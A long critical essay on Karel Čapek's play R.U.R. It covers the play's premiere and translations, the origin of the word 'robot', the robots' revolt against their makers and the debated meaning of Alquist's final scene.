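# Karel Čapek's R.U.R.: the play that introduced the word "robot" and its use as a parable about AI

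## What is R.U.R., and where did the word "robot" come from?

*R.U.R.*, short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*, is a Czech play by Karel Čapek about a factory that makes artificial workers, who rise up and kill all but one human. The word "robot" comes from the play. Čapek (1890–1938) held a doctorate in philosophy from Charles University in Prague and wrote for the newspaper *Lidové noviny*. His other works include the novel *War with the Newts* and *The Insect Play*, which he wrote with his brother Josef, a painter. In *The Insect Play*, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Čapek, Karel*, insects perform vaudeville routines that match human behaviour.

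The Prague publisher Aventinum brought out *R.U.R.* in 1920, with a cover by Josef. The National Theatre in Prague planned to give the premiere, and Klicpera, an amateur company in the town of Hradec Králové, planned to stage the play afterwards. The National Theatre postponed its opening, but nobody told the amateurs, who gave the first performance on 2 January 1921, directed by a state railway inspector. The professional production opened on 25 January. *85 let Čapkových Robotů a jejich proměn* (Horáková, 2006) gives its cast list, in which Eva Vrchlická plays both the heroine and the robot with the same name.

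### Plot

The whole play takes place on the island where the company has its factory. In the introductory scene, Helena Glory, a businessman's daughter, arrives on behalf of the League of Humanity, which wants to free the robots. Harry Domin, the director general, tells her how the company began. She mistakes his robot typist for a human woman and his fellow directors for robots. The directors include Dr. Gall, the head of research; Busman, the commercial director; and Alquist, the builder. They assure her that robots want nothing, and that when robots occasionally smash things and grind their teeth, which the men call robot cramp, the cause is a production fault. Domin proposes to Helena and gets her to agree to marry him within about five minutes.

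Act one opens ten years later. Governments have used robots as soldiers, and people have stopped having children. A robot named Radius smashes some moulds and tells Helena that he wants to be the master of people, but she saves him from being scrapped. Horrified that people no longer have children, she burns Rossum's manuscript, the only written formula for making robots. A mail boat brings leaflets calling on all robots to exterminate mankind, and robots surround the house.

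During the siege in act two, Gall confesses that he secretly altered a few hundred robots to make them more like people, and Helena admits that she begged him to. Busman proposes to trade the manuscript for safe passage, so Helena has to confess that she burned it. Busman takes half a billion in cash out to the robots and dies on the electrified fence. The robots storm the house and kill everyone but Alquist, whom Radius spares because he works with his hands.

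In act three the robots, who cannot make more of themselves, order Alquist to rediscover the formula. Their leader, Damon, submits to dissection to help him find it, but the attempt fails. Alquist then finds that Primus and the robot Helena, both made by Gall, are each willing to die to save the other, and he sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

### What the robots are

Čapek's robots are artificial people of flesh and blood, with none of the metal that most people now associate with robots. They are close to what later science fiction calls androids, and their closest modern counterparts are the replicants in the film *Blade Runner*.

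Domin explains the invention to Helena in the introductory scene of Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921, trans. David Wyllie). Old Rossum, a scientist, came to the island in 1920 to study marine biology, and in 1932 he discovered a substance that behaved like living tissue although its chemistry was different. He wanted to build a complete human being from it, including the appendix and tonsils, to prove that the world had no need of God. He spent years making an artificial dog that looked like a malformed deer and died within days, and ten years making a man who lived for three days.

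His nephew, young Rossum, an engineer, had no patience with this. He went through human anatomy to see what he could leave out, reasoning that a worker no more needs to play the violin than a petrol engine needs tassels. "The best sort of worker is the cheapest worker," Domin says, meaning the one with the fewest needs. The resulting robot can repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia word for word from memory, but it never has a new idea. It has no sense of taste and feels almost no pain. Female robots exist only because customers expect typists and housemaids to be women.

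In the play's factory, each mixer prepares enough dough for a thousand robots at a time. The plant also has vats for livers and brains, a bone factory, a spinning mill for nerve fibres and veins, and another mill that makes intestines by the kilometre. In the assembly room, the parts pass from one worker to the next, which Domin compares to making a car. The finished bodies go to a drying room and then into storage, where they get used to existing before a kind of schooling in speech, writing and arithmetic. The factory ships fifteen thousand robots a day. Each costs 120 dollars including clothes, replaces two and a half human workers, and lasts twenty years at most.

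The robots are made in a factory, but they are alive, or very nearly. The robot Radius winces when Gall pricks him with a needle, and when the factory's machines go wrong in the last act, they produce bloody meat.

The robots in the early staging looked human. Čapek's directions call for ordinary clothes in the introductory scene, and afterwards for belted linen blouses with a brass number on the chest. Josef designed the costumes for the National Theatre and, according to Horáková, dressed the robot labourers in blue overalls modelled on a factory hand's. Only the actors' stiff faces and clipped movements showed that the robots were not human. How stiff they should seem depends partly on the translation. Jonathan Bolton argues in *Prove You’re Not a Robot* (2024) that the Czech adjective in the stage direction, *úseční*, suggests someone brusque or abrupt, and that the word "choppy" in a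 recent English version makes the robots too much like clockwork.

Horáková traces the first appearance of a metal robot on stage to a Paris production of *R.U.R.* that opened on 26 March 1924, little more than three years after the premiere. Čapek protested against the change to metal robots in a 1935 newspaper column, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (English translation 1996).

### The word "robot"

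The word "robot" came from Karel Čapek's brother Josef. Karel told the story in *Lidové noviny* on 24 December 1933, in a short comic piece about "the author" and "the painter", which Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) prints in English. In the story, the idea for the play came to Karel all at once, and he ran to tell Josef, who was at his easel with a brush in his mouth. Karel said that he did not know what to call the artificial workers. He had considered *Laboři*, from the Latin *labor*, but found it too bookish (*papírové*, "papery", in the Czech). "Then call them Roboti," Josef mumbled round the brush, and carried on painting.

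Čapek wrote this thirteen years after the play came out, and he meant it to be funny, so he may have made up the detail about the brush. But he clearly credits the word to Josef. Some reference works say it first appeared earlier, in Josef's story *Opilec* ("The Drunkard"), which was included in a 1917 collection. Horáková points out that this is a mistake, because Josef calls the mechanical double in that story a *mechanismus*.

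Most dictionaries derive *roboti* from *robota*, the Czech word for the forced labour that serfs owed their lord. Bolton, who teaches Slavic literature at Harvard, is more cautious because *robota* does not appear in the anecdote. Josef may simply have suggested that his brother use a Slavic root instead of a Latin one. Slavic languages form many of their words for work from *rob-* and *rab-*, and in Old Church Slavonic *rab* meant a servant or slave.

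That is fair about Josef, and nobody can now know what he had in mind. The link is firmer for Karel, and Bolton provides the best evidence for it. In May 1920, six months before the play appeared, Karel reviewed a book on creative labour by Jindřich Fleischner. He used *robota* there alongside subjugation and slavery, and described machines as iron slaves that had made human ones unnecessary. Czech readers would have recognised the association too. In Josef Jungmann's Czech-German dictionary of the 1830s, *robota* means the fixed number of days that a serf owed, but also servitude, hard or unpleasant work in general, and work done badly because it is done under duress. By the twentieth century people could use the word for a dull office job.

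Čapek gave the company in the play an English name, so Czech readers in 1920 first saw the word in its English form, "Robots", in the subtitle. Bolton thinks it would have sounded foreign to them, perhaps American.

### Older uses in German and English

"Robot" was already a word in German and English, but it referred to the labour rather than the labourer. On 7 September 1775, the Habsburg ruler Maria Theresa issued a decree on serf labour in Moravia titled *Robotpatent für das Markgrafthum Mähren*. English took the word from German. Interesting Literature's *The interesting origins of a ubiquitous word* (2016) quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines this older "robot" as a central European system of serfdom in which tenants paid their rent in forced labour, with a first citation from 1839.

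The etymological article *robot / android* (2025) reproduces a passage from a book of that year, John Paget's *Hungary and Transylvania*, in which Paget complains about "rent by robot or forced labour". He objects that the peasant owes a set number of days but no set amount of work, which he calls "a direct premium on idleness". The Austrian Empire abolished the system after the revolutions of 1848, and the English word had little left to refer to.

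The new sense of "robot" reached English before the play did. In the April 1922 issue of the American magazine *The Dial*, Edward Moore summarised the plot in a letter from Prague and described the robots, already a little misleadingly, as "mechanical men". That December, a newspaper film critic wrote, without mentioning Čapek, that Harold Lloyd might as well have used a robot in place of his leading lady. In 1930 Londoners were calling automatic traffic signals robots, and South Africans still do.

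The old American acting edition, Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), has a note at the front that "robot" is Czech for "worker". This translation is loose, because the established Czech noun was *robota*, which refers to a burden rather than a person.

### The name Rossum

"Rossum" is a pun on *rozum*, the Czech word for reason or intellect. Moore noticed it in 1922 and suggested translating the title as "Knowall's Universal Hands". Čapek himself offered "Mr. Intellectual" or "Mr. Brain" in an interview with the London *Saturday Review*, which Jordan quotes in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*. In the same interview, he described old Rossum as a typical nineteenth-century materialist and young Rossum as the modern scientist, who sees an experiment as a step toward industrial production. Nearly all English versions leave the name unchanged, so most readers miss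 the pun. In their 1999 translation, however, Peter Majer and Cathy Porter call the family Reason.

### Which text a reader may have

The text of *R.U.R.* differs a good deal between editions. Čapek revised the play for a second Czech edition in 1921. Paul Selver made the first English translation, from either the 1920 edition or a manuscript close to it, and Nigel Playfair adapted it for the London stage. No copy of Selver's original translation is known to survive.

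The Selver–Playfair version was the one published, and its text varies between editions. Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022) compares three English editions, from Doubleday, Samuel French and Oxford University Press, all with a copyright date of 1923. The two American editions leave out Alquist's closing speech. The Selver–Playfair version drops Damon, gives most of his lines to Radius, and shortens the last act.

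English editions number the acts differently from Čapek's original, which has a comic prelude and three acts. American editions call the prelude act one and the last act an epilogue, while the Oxford edition has four acts. A critic's "act two" may therefore be the morning on which Helena burns the manuscript or the siege that follows, depending on the edition.

| Text | What to know about it |
|---|---|
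| Czech first edition, 1920 | Prelude and three acts |
| Czech second edition, 1921 | Čapek's revision |
| Selver–Playfair, 1923 | Abridged; the Samuel French edition is free online |
| Claudia Novack-Jones, 1989 | Complete, from the 1921 text; Penguin has reprinted it |
| David Wyllie, 2006, revised 2014 | Complete and free online |
| Štěpán Šimek, 2024 | Complete, from the 1920 text; MIT Press prints it with twenty essays by various contributors, mostly scientists |

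Bolton calls the Selver–Playfair changes "drastic and unacceptable" and recommends Novack-Jones's translation as readable and accurate. A reviewer for Issues in Science and Technology found Šimek's version "bracing". Wyllie's is the easiest complete text to find, though it has some modernised details, such as Helena asking whether there has been a fax.

### How the play spread

By 1923 *R.U.R.* had been translated into thirty languages. The Theatre Guild, a New York company interested in new European drama, opened its production at the Garrick Theatre on 9 October 1922 and gave 184 performances. Spencer Tracy and Pat O'Brien, both later film stars, made their Broadway debuts in it as robots. The London production opened at St Martin's Theatre on 24 April 1923. The play also ran in Vienna and Berlin that year, and in Paris and Tokyo in 1924.

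In London, the play attracted interest beyond theatre reviews. On 21 June 1923, St Martin's Theatre held a public discussion of it with speakers including George Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and Commander Kenworthy, a member of Parliament.

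## Why do the robots revolt?

Čapek's characters disagree about why the robots revolt, and he never says who is right. Trapped in the house in act two, the managers blame European politics, the invention itself, the shareholders, Gall's changes to the robots and the size of the market. The robots give other reasons when Alquist asks them in the last act. Replying to critics, Čapek wrote to *The Saturday Review* that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots," as quoted in Seton Hill University's *RUR*.

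### The cheapest worker

Many of the human traits that young Rossum left out of his design for the robot were wants. In Domin's words, he "threw out the man and put in the robot". Čapek described robots more simply in the London *Evening Standard* in 1924 as "humans capable of work but not thinking", a line that The Orwell Society repeats from an essay by Julyan Cartwright.

The company sells its robots on price. Busman tells Helena that a robot costs 120 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and that its labour costs three quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Manufacturers who do not buy robots go bankrupt. Half a million "tropical" robots are growing wheat in Argentina. Helena has come to speak for the oppressed, and Busman is delighted that she does not know the price of bread. In Europe it has fallen to two cents a loaf, and he expects it to fall to a tenth of a cent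 within five years.

Helena's League of Humanity wants to free the robots and have them paid wages. The managers find this funny. They already let missionaries and anarchists preach to the robots, because robots remember everything they hear but do nothing about it. Hallemeier, who heads the institute for robot psychology, asks what a robot would buy with its wages, since it doesn't care whether it eats pineapples or straw. Fabry, the technical director, offers to enrol all the managers in the League, saying that people should always treat a machine properly.

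These jokes are hard to answer if robots really want nothing. Domin has already given Helena a demonstration by ordering his typist, Sulla, to the dissection room. Sulla doesn't object, and when asked what would happen to her there, she says she would stop moving.

Robot cramp, a kind of seizure, is the one fact that does not fit the company's view that robots have no soul. Hallemeier mentions it when Helena asks whether robots have any courage, and admits that they have occasionally "shown some resistance". The company scraps any robot that has a seizure. Helena insists that the seizures are the robots' soul, and Fabry asks her whether a soul begins with grinding teeth.

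Gall is working on nerves that would let robots feel pain, though Domin thinks he is studying the cramp. Young Rossum simplified the nervous system too far, and robots now damage themselves by pushing their hands into machinery. Pain would protect them. Helena asks whether it would make them any happier, and Gall answers, "Quite the opposite, but it will be a technical improvement." *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011), in The New Atlantis, describes R.U.R. as a play in which several apparently benign motives help to destroy humanity. Gall's motive here is humbler, since he only wants to reduce breakages.

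### Domin's promise and Alquist's objection

Domin tells Helena that within ten years robots will produce so much that everything will be free. He says everyone will lose their jobs but no longer need them, and people will live only to perfect themselves. He concedes that some terrible things may happen first. Alquist asks whether there was not something good in serving others, and some dignity in being tired after a day's labour.

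The Czech writer Ivan Klíma, in *Čapek’s Modern Apocalypse*, thinks Čapek sided with Alquist. Čapek had studied the American pragmatists and distrusted any system presented as right for everyone. Klíma finds the same two types of character throughout Čapek’s work: a dreamer who wants to remake the world in one great act, and a modest person who would rather do a small job well. In act one, Alquist is already frightened of progress and spends his days on the scaffolding laying bricks.

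Susan Stepney (2019), in *R.U.R. and the test of time*, is less patient with Alquist, whose praise of toil sounds to her like that of privileged people who think hard work is good for others. She is just as critical of Domin, whom she calls a blinkered visionary. But Čapek does give Domin a serious argument. During the siege, Domin still says that he wanted nobody to "go stupid standing at somebody else's machines", and nobody in the room replies that such work was harmless. The weakness of his plan is clearer in the Selver–Playfair version of the play, where he wants an aristocracy "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves".

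Ten years after Domin makes his promise, a newspaper reports that a week has passed without a recorded birth. Gall tells Helena that there is a surplus of labour, that mankind is no longer needed, and that it is almost as if making robots were an offence against nature. Alquist blames idleness. He says women will not bear children to men who have become useless in a world where nobody has to work or look after anyone. Helena's nanny, Nana, says that God is punishing people for trying to create life.

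None of them describes a mechanism, and Stepney counts the sterility among the things Čapek leaves unexplained. But the revolt does not fully explain humanity's end because, as Jordan points out, humans were doomed before Radius led the robots against them.

### From smashed robots to the manifesto

In act one, Helena recalls the first steps toward the revolt. Workers rose up against the robots and began smashing them. People gave the robots weapons to defend themselves, and the robots killed many of the workers. Governments then turned robots into soldiers, and there were many wars. Domin tells her that he expected all this and that it was only a transitional stage.

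The company never asked what its customers wanted robots for. In the Selver–Playfair version, as quoted by Michigan Tech, Helena excuses her husband, Domin, by saying that he cannot know how buyers will use the robots, and that when an order comes "he must just send them".

In a week-old newspaper, Helena and Nana read that robot soldiers in a Balkan war have massacred more than seven hundred thousand people. The robots were following a commander's orders, and Helena quickly notices that the commander was human. Nana dismisses as unimportant a report lower on the page that robots in Le Havre have formed their first union.

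The managers have seen the same report, including the union's call to all the robots of the world. Since it arrived, the telegrams have stopped, and so have the ships, which used to come twenty a day. The managers have halted production and have a gunboat ready in the harbour, which Domin ordered six months earlier after the first signs of trouble. When the mail boat arrives exactly on time, they celebrate, because they take a working timetable as proof that people are still in charge. The boat carries no post except bundles of leaflets, and Fabry remarks that robots are very keen on punctuality.

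In the manifesto printed on the leaflets, the robots declare that man is their enemy and parasite, and that they are stronger and more intelligent than he is. They call on all robots to kill every man and woman. They want to keep the factories, railways, mines and raw materials, destroy everything else, and then go back to work: "it is imperative that work continue."

The managers call this monstrous, but much of the robots' reasoning is the managers' own. In the introductory scene, Busman tells Helena that people cost too much, and Fabry says that they are unproductive and not good enough for modern technology. The robots accept that judgement and act on it. They do not ask for the wages or rest that the League wanted for them. When they reappear in the last act, they have lengthened their working hours and run out of room to store what they make.

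### Radius

Radius is one of the robots Gall altered, and he has the biggest brain in the world. Helena put him in the library so that he could read about everything and prove that robots are people's equals. After he smashes the moulds, the staff tie him up, and Helena sends for him before they can scrap him.

Helena asks Radius why he hates people so much. He answers that they can't work like robots and only give orders and say unnecessary words. She asks whether anyone has harmed him, and he names no injury. When he says he wants no master, she promises that nobody would give him orders. He then says he wants to be the master of others, and she suggests putting him in charge of other robots. "I wish to be the master of people," he replies. Like Sulla, he is unmoved by the threat of the scrap heap, but he has acquired an ambition that Sulla could not have understood.

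After Helena saves Radius, Gall examines him and concludes the fit was not robot cramp and may have been "some kind of rage or defiance". His first response to the news, "Radius too, eh?", suggests that Gall has seen it in other robots. Helena asks whether hatred also makes the altered robots more like people. Gall shrugs and says that even hatred is progress.

Radius's complaint is about competence. Jordan argues that the people in the play measure worth by industrial productivity, and that the robots surpass them by that measure. Radius judges his owners by the same standard, and he applies it consistently, later sparing Alquist because he works with his hands. Radius's victory speech differs between translations. In David Wyllie's, he announces that the world belongs to the strongest. In the older English version, which Jordan quotes, he says that mankind gave the robots too little life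 and adds, "We wanted more life", which makes him sound more like a wronged servant.

### The managers look for someone to blame

During the siege, the robots turn the gunboat's guns on the house. Gall curses Europe for dragging robots into its politics and teaching them to fight. This explains their weapons and skill, but not necessarily why they revolt. As Stepney objects, robot soldiers could still have been emotionless drones obeying orders.

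The robots themselves place more emphasis on the wars when explaining their revolt. "You gave us weapons," one of them tells Alquist in the last act. "We had to become the masters." Damon, who by then heads the robot government, tells Alquist to read the history books. Damon has concluded from them that being like people requires domination and murder.

Alquist answers Gall that the crime was making robots at all. Without robots there could be no revolt, but this does not explain why they rebelled after years of obedience. He also makes a more specific charge, that mankind is about to perish for the sake of profit. He says young Rossum thought only of making millions and the shareholders thought only of dividends. Domin replies furiously that he would not have worked an hour for dividends, and that he made robots because he hated poverty and wanted people to be free. Both men may be right,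 because Domin's motives did not affect who could buy a robot.

Then Gall confesses that he changed the robots' "level of irritability". He says they stopped being machines, became aware of their strength and began to hate mankind. Helena, who had begged him to do it, explains that she felt sorry for the robots and was afraid of them. She had hoped that if they were a little more like people, they could not hate people so much, but Domin tells her that nobody could hate man as much as man.

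### Busman's sum

Busman offers to act as advocate for Helena or Gall, whichever they prefer. In answer to his questions, Gall says he started changing robots three years ago and has changed no more than a few hundred. Busman works out that this is one robot in every million, so the changes have "practically no significance at all".

If Gall changed 300 robots, Busman's ratio implies that there are 300 million in the world. The output that Domin gave in the introductory scene is too low for that. Even the best robots last no more than twenty years, so at 15,000 a day the number in existence could never pass about 110 million:

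15,000 × 365 × 20 ≈ 110 million

The factory would have to make about 41,000 robots a day to maintain 300 million. Either output has grown in the ten years since Domin gave his figure, or Busman is rounding. The difference hardly affects Busman's argument, because 300 robots among 110 million would still be about one in 365,000.

His conclusion is also weak because he has shown only that the changed robots are too few to fight a war, and a few hundred would be enough to start one. Helena recognises Radius at the head of the robots outside the house. Damon, the best robot Gall ever made, went to a firm in Le Havre, the city where the first robot union formed. Čapek never says that Damon founded the union, but the coincidence suggests a link. The timing also suggests that Gall was responsible. Domin can't understand why robots that no agitator or saviour could stir have suddenly organised,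 and the only change to them that anyone mentions is the one Gall began three years earlier.

Stepney suggests that the few changed robots, or perhaps Radius alone, learned to hate and gave the order to kill, and that the unchanged majority carried it out as they would any other order. The Balkan massacre shows that robots would kill on command. The attack on the house also fits this explanation, because the robots stand in silence until the signal comes, then report to Radius as they finish each room and ask him whether to kill Alquist.

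Robot cramp makes it hard to put the whole blame on Gall. Hallemeier described it, and called it resistance, about seven years before Gall changed anything. Gall says Radius's fit is something different, but he has only looked briefly at Radius's eyes and jabbed him once with a needle, and he admits that he does not know what the fit was. Some of the old robots may have been refusing to work all along. The robots in the last act also say that they were once machines and gained a soul through "pain and horror". This recalls the pain nerves, which Gall was developing for industrial reasons long before Helena persuaded him to do anything else. Čapek does not say how many robots received them.

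### Too many orders

Busman instead blames the number of robots, and says a revolt was inevitable once they were stronger than people. That does not follow, since a strong servant may stay obedient. He explains more convincingly why nobody stopped production in time. The managers talked about progress and believed they controlled production, but they were filling orders, and he says each "miserable, greedy, dirty new order" added a pebble to the avalanche. Gall makes much the same point earlier, when he tells Helena that the public would lynch anyone who urged the company to stop, because robots make life so much easier. The Selver–Playfair version cuts Busman's speech to a few lines about demand controlling output, so early English-speaking audiences missed most of this argument.

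In the *Fortune* article *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, Aris Alexander (2026) calls *R.U.R.* an economics play. Alisa Zhulina, who teaches theatre studies at New York University, told him, "Čapek’s robots, they’re serfs, essentially." She connects them to the efficiency movement of the time, when people were trying to perfect the worker and the machine and to merge the two. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Frederick Taylor had promised to remove the waste from every motion on the factory floor. Zhulina also calls Čapek "more a liberal than a communist", which is a reason not to read the robots' manifesto as his own programme.

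Alexander argues that the danger in the play, an economy that no longer needs to pay its people, would appear only when companies' books are added together, not in any one company's accounts. Something very similar happens to Busman, who is doing the accounts during the siege when it occurs to him that history is made by small everyday needs rather than great dreams.

The comparison with serfs is limited because a serf owed his lord a fixed number of days, while a robot has no time of its own. When Helena speaks of someone employing a robot, Domin corrects her, since robots are bought. Alexander describes a workforce that never demands a wage "until it does", but Čapek's robots go straight from working for nothing to wanting to rule, without ever demanding a wage.

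### The manuscript

Before the leaflets arrive, the managers believe they can defeat a revolt without fighting. They plan to sail away with Rossum's manuscript and leave the factory idle, and Domin expects the robots to surrender within a month. His plan can work only if the robots fear dying out, which means they must have changed since he assured Helena that robots do not cling to life.

Domin also has a plan to prevent the next revolt. He wants to replace the one factory making universal robots with a factory in every country making "national robots" of different colours and languages. People would train each kind to hate the others for ever, so that robots could never unite again. Helena is horrified, but Domin says that mankind needs only another hundred years, whatever the consequences. A few hours later, Gall will blame the disaster on the kind of national hatred that Domin plans to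 teach the robots. The robots surround the house before Domin can begin.

Helena has already ruined the first plan. That morning she burned both copies of the manuscript, hoping that the factory would close and they could all leave. She did not know that the robots had revolted or that the men were counting on the manuscript, because they had agreed to keep the news from her. "Matters like this are not for you," Domin tells her after she has burned the papers.

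The managers discover the loss in act two, after voting to trade the formula for their lives. Domin finds one charred scrap in the fireplace, with part of an instruction to add something called biogene. Gall remembers most of the process but cannot reproduce biogene or an enzyme, and the robots cannot live without them. He thinks rediscovering them might take years. The robots had already resolved to kill everyone, so the burning did not cause the attack, but it leaves the managers with only Busman's cash to offer. Fabry tells Helena she was quite right, because the robots will now die out within twenty years.

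## What does the ending with Alquist mean?

At the end of *R.U.R.*, Alquist, the last man on earth, blesses two robots who have fallen in love and sends them out to begin the world again. Critics have disagreed since 1922 about how hopeful this is, partly because the American editions of the English text left out Alquist's closing speech. But the full text is ambiguous too, since Čapek never shows whether the couple can have children.

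### Why the robots spare Alquist

Alquist, the company's builder, thinks it is better to lay one brick than to draw up plans that are too big. When the robots attack the house, he turns down a gun and answers "Die" to Domin's question about what he is going to do.

Two robots drag Alquist in and tell Radius that he did not shoot. Radius orders them to kill him, then looks at him and changes his mind, because Alquist "works with his hands like a robot". Mary Anne Fox, in an essay in *ICarbS, Volume 4, Issue 2* (Koch, 1981), says that the robots spare him because he refused to fight them. But Radius already knows that when he orders the killing, so Alquist's trade must have saved him. Radius wants him to build houses for new robots.

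The robots soon find that they cannot make more robots. Their machines turn out shapeless lumps in which skin does not stick to flesh, or flesh to bone. Seton Hill University points out that this reverses a miracle in the Bible, in which dry bones grow flesh again. In the Selver–Playfair version, eight million robots have died within a year, and the rest have at most twenty years left. Meanwhile, they have mined a billion tons of coal for future generations.

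The robots turn to Alquist for the formula, but he isn't a scientist. A synopsis at the front of the play's American acting edition describes their error as having "saved the wrong man." Helena burned the manuscript, and the managers who knew parts of the process are dead. Alquist leafs through books he doesn't understand and smashes a test tube in frustration.

The Spectator's review of the London production, *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923), found it hard to believe that the formula could be lost. It argued that a factory making robots by the hundred thousand would need hundreds of printed copies, and that nobody would write a tragedy about Mr. Ford losing the formula for his cars. The objection is fair, but Čapek needs the loss to make the victorious robots depend on the species they have wiped out.

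Alquist tells the robots to find people. They have sent ships and expeditions everywhere and found nobody. When they threaten to kill him, he invites them to do it.

### Damon on the dissecting table

The robots who visit Alquist are no longer indifferent to death. One asks him to have pity because they are afraid. Another says that the voice of the people they killed laments inside them and speaks of eternity: "We are their sons!" Kamila Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, notes that in Czech the robots say they "have become souls", while in the English versions she compared they acquire souls or become beings with souls. She interprets the voices the robots hear as their shared guilty conscience.

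Damon, who heads the robot government, orders Alquist to experiment on living robots. Alquist protests that he is too old, his hands shake and he has never killed anyone. Damon only repeats the order, so Alquist chooses him for the experiment. Damon asks, "Why must it be me?" Alquist asks whether he is unwilling, and Damon says he will go.

The dissection takes place in the next room. The audience hears Damon scream and, between screams, order Alquist to cut. Alquist runs out in a bloody coat, unable to continue, and Radius calls after him that Damon is still alive. Then Damon staggers in, wrapped in a bloody sheet, and says it is better to be alive. Other robots lead him away. Alquist has learned nothing about how to make robots, and he washes his hands over and over.

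Domin's typist Sulla was just as willing to go to the dissecting room, but Damon comes out of it wanting to live. English-speaking audiences of the 1920s did not see this, because the Selver–Playfair version sends Radius in Damon's place, and Alquist comes straight back out without cutting him. In a letter that Fox quotes, Theresa Helburn, the director of the Theatre Guild, explained that the company had been "obliged to cut some of the bloody horror".

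### Primus and the robot Helena

Alquist falls asleep in the laboratory, and two young robots, Primus and Helena, come in. Gall made both on the same day from the same material, and named Helena after Domin's wife. Primus reads Alquist's notes on the secret of life, but Helena is more interested in the sunrise. She tells him about an abandoned house and garden where she plays with two dogs and their puppies. Everyone says she is no good for work, and she doesn't know what she is. Primus says she is beautiful. She combs his hair and laughs at the result, and the laughter wakes Alquist, who thinks people have come back.

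When Alquist learns that Primus and Helena are robots, he tests them by telling Primus to take Helena to the dissecting room. Primus threatens to smash Alquist's head in with a stick, then kneels and begs to be cut open in her place. Alquist sends for Helena and says that he will dissect Primus instead. She cries, offers herself, and threatens to jump out of the window if Primus goes in. Primus finally tells Alquist that he won't be killing anyone, because "we belong to each other." Alquist lets them go and calls them Adam and Eve.

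The Spectator's reviewer thought that power had made robots more human, and that the fear of dying out had then taught Primus and the robot Helena to love. But Gall was already secretly altering robots when he built the pair, and the changes that gave Radius his hatred may also have made these two devoted to each other. If so, the human Helena's request for those changes helped to destroy mankind and also produced the only couple who might replace it.

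### The missing speech

Once he is alone, Alquist pours the contents of his test tubes on the floor and throws down his books. He opens a Bible and reads the verses from Genesis in which God creates man and woman on the sixth day, tells them to multiply, and gives them dominion over the animals. Then he kneels and asks God to let him depart in peace, the prayer Simeon says in Luke's Gospel after seeing the infant Jesus. Alquist tells his dead friends that none of their inventions compares with this girl and boy, who have invented love. He says that life will begin again, naked and small, and will not perish.

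Translators disagree about what else will survive. In Wyllie's version, Alquist says that mankind's cities, art and philosophies "will not pass away". In the translation that Fox prints, they will all have been "for nothing", and only life goes on. The translation in Fox makes better sense, because in both texts Alquist then says that the buildings and machines will fall into ruin and that people will forget the names of the great.

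None of this appears in the American editions of 1923. The Samuel French text stops at "Adam—Eve", and the Doubleday text adds only that the world is theirs. Kinyon writes as if every Selver text ended there, but the Oxford edition includes a long closing speech, at least in the 1966 printing that Blackbird reproduces.

Čapek knew about the cut. In June 1923 he sent the final lines to Edward Marsh, an English civil servant and patron of the arts, and described them as "suppressed" in the English version. His copy lacks some sentences found in both Czech editions. Fox thought Čapek had written it out from memory, while Robert Philmus, who studied the English texts in 2001, thought it might come from an earlier draft, perhaps the one Selver translated. Philmus also found that the Lord Chamberlain's Office, which licensed plays in Britain, had objected to Alquist quoting the Bible on stage,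 which is a likely reason for the cut in London.

The cut leaves nobody on stage to say that life will continue. John Corbin of *The New York Times* called the shortened ending "vague and flabby" and suspected that the adapters had spoiled it. Helburn assured him that two Czechs had checked the translation word for word and found it very accurate, and that the Guild had only made the scene a little less sentimental. Corbin accepted this and decided that Čapek was a nihilist who wanted to sweep away civilization and start again in the Stone Age with a humanity made of "sugar and glue".

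Fox believes that the full text would have corrected him. It would have shown him that Čapek was not in despair, but it might also have confirmed part of his complaint, since Alquist is happy even though he says that everything people built is finished. Some audiences could find hope without the speech. In the acting edition's synopsis, "mankind is about to start afresh", and The Spectator's reviewer, who admired the play as melodrama but not as a play of ideas, saw "a new Adam and Eve" and did not mention any gloom.

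### Does life continue?

The hopeful interpretation rests on Alquist's test, in which Primus and Helena offer to die for each other, something the managers thought no robot could do. Fox argues that Čapek wanted to show that humanity can survive a catastrophe of its own making if it keeps the capacity for joy, spiritual growth and love. She treats the robots as a symbol, first of people as industry has made them and then of what people must become to be free of industry.

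This works well as symbolism but fits the story less easily, because Alquist says plainly that his own kind is gone. He celebrates the survival of life in beings whom people made and who may deserve to be called their children. A spectator who wanted the human race to survive could understand this and still be disappointed by the ending.

There is also no evidence that the new couple can reproduce. The robots tell Alquist that people did not make them able to, and in the Selver–Playfair version they call themselves sterile. The strongest evidence against it is Gall's speech in act one. In Seton Hill University's summary, he imagines that if the robot Helena ever woke up, she would hate him for giving her beauty and a body that cannot know love or bear a child. He was wrong about love, so he may have been wrong about children. Helena also tells Primus that her whole body aches and that something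 has happened to her which she will not describe, and Čapek does not explain what it is.

If Gall was right, Primus and Helena will wear out within twenty years like the other robots, and Alquist is wrong to see them as the first people of a new world. He has good reason to deceive himself. He is old, lonely and exhausted, he has just tortured Damon for nothing, and for months he has been begging the robots to find another living human.

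Early audiences tended to add children to the ending. Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922), which took the Czech play for a Russian one, said that one or two robots had developed enough "to mate and increase their kind". The New York production apparently went further, since Corbin describes a radiant mother coming out of a woodcutter's hut carrying a newborn baby. This scene is not in Čapek's text, and Fox could not find it in the published translation. Whoever added it must have felt that the love scene alone did not settle whether the robots would have children.

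### Does mastery return?

Kinyon is suspicious of the ending for another reason. She argues that Alquist, in his joy, returns to the desire for mastery that has already destroyed mankind.

Kinyon begins with Radius and the German philosopher Hegel. In Hegel's account of master and slave, two people fight because each wants the other to recognise him. The one who is ready to risk death becomes the master. His victory is unstable, because he depends on the slave's labour and the slave gains independence through that work. Killing the opponent is even worse for the winner, since a dead man cannot recognise anyone. Radius does not fear the scrap heap, and he wants to be the master of people. Kinyon notices that he says this with the pronoun *já* ("I"), which Czech verbs do not need and which he has just left out. He then has all the people killed, which leaves him with no one to be master of.

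A detail in the Selver–Playfair text supports her. When Radius comes to ask for the formula, he addresses Alquist, the one man he has spared, as "Master".

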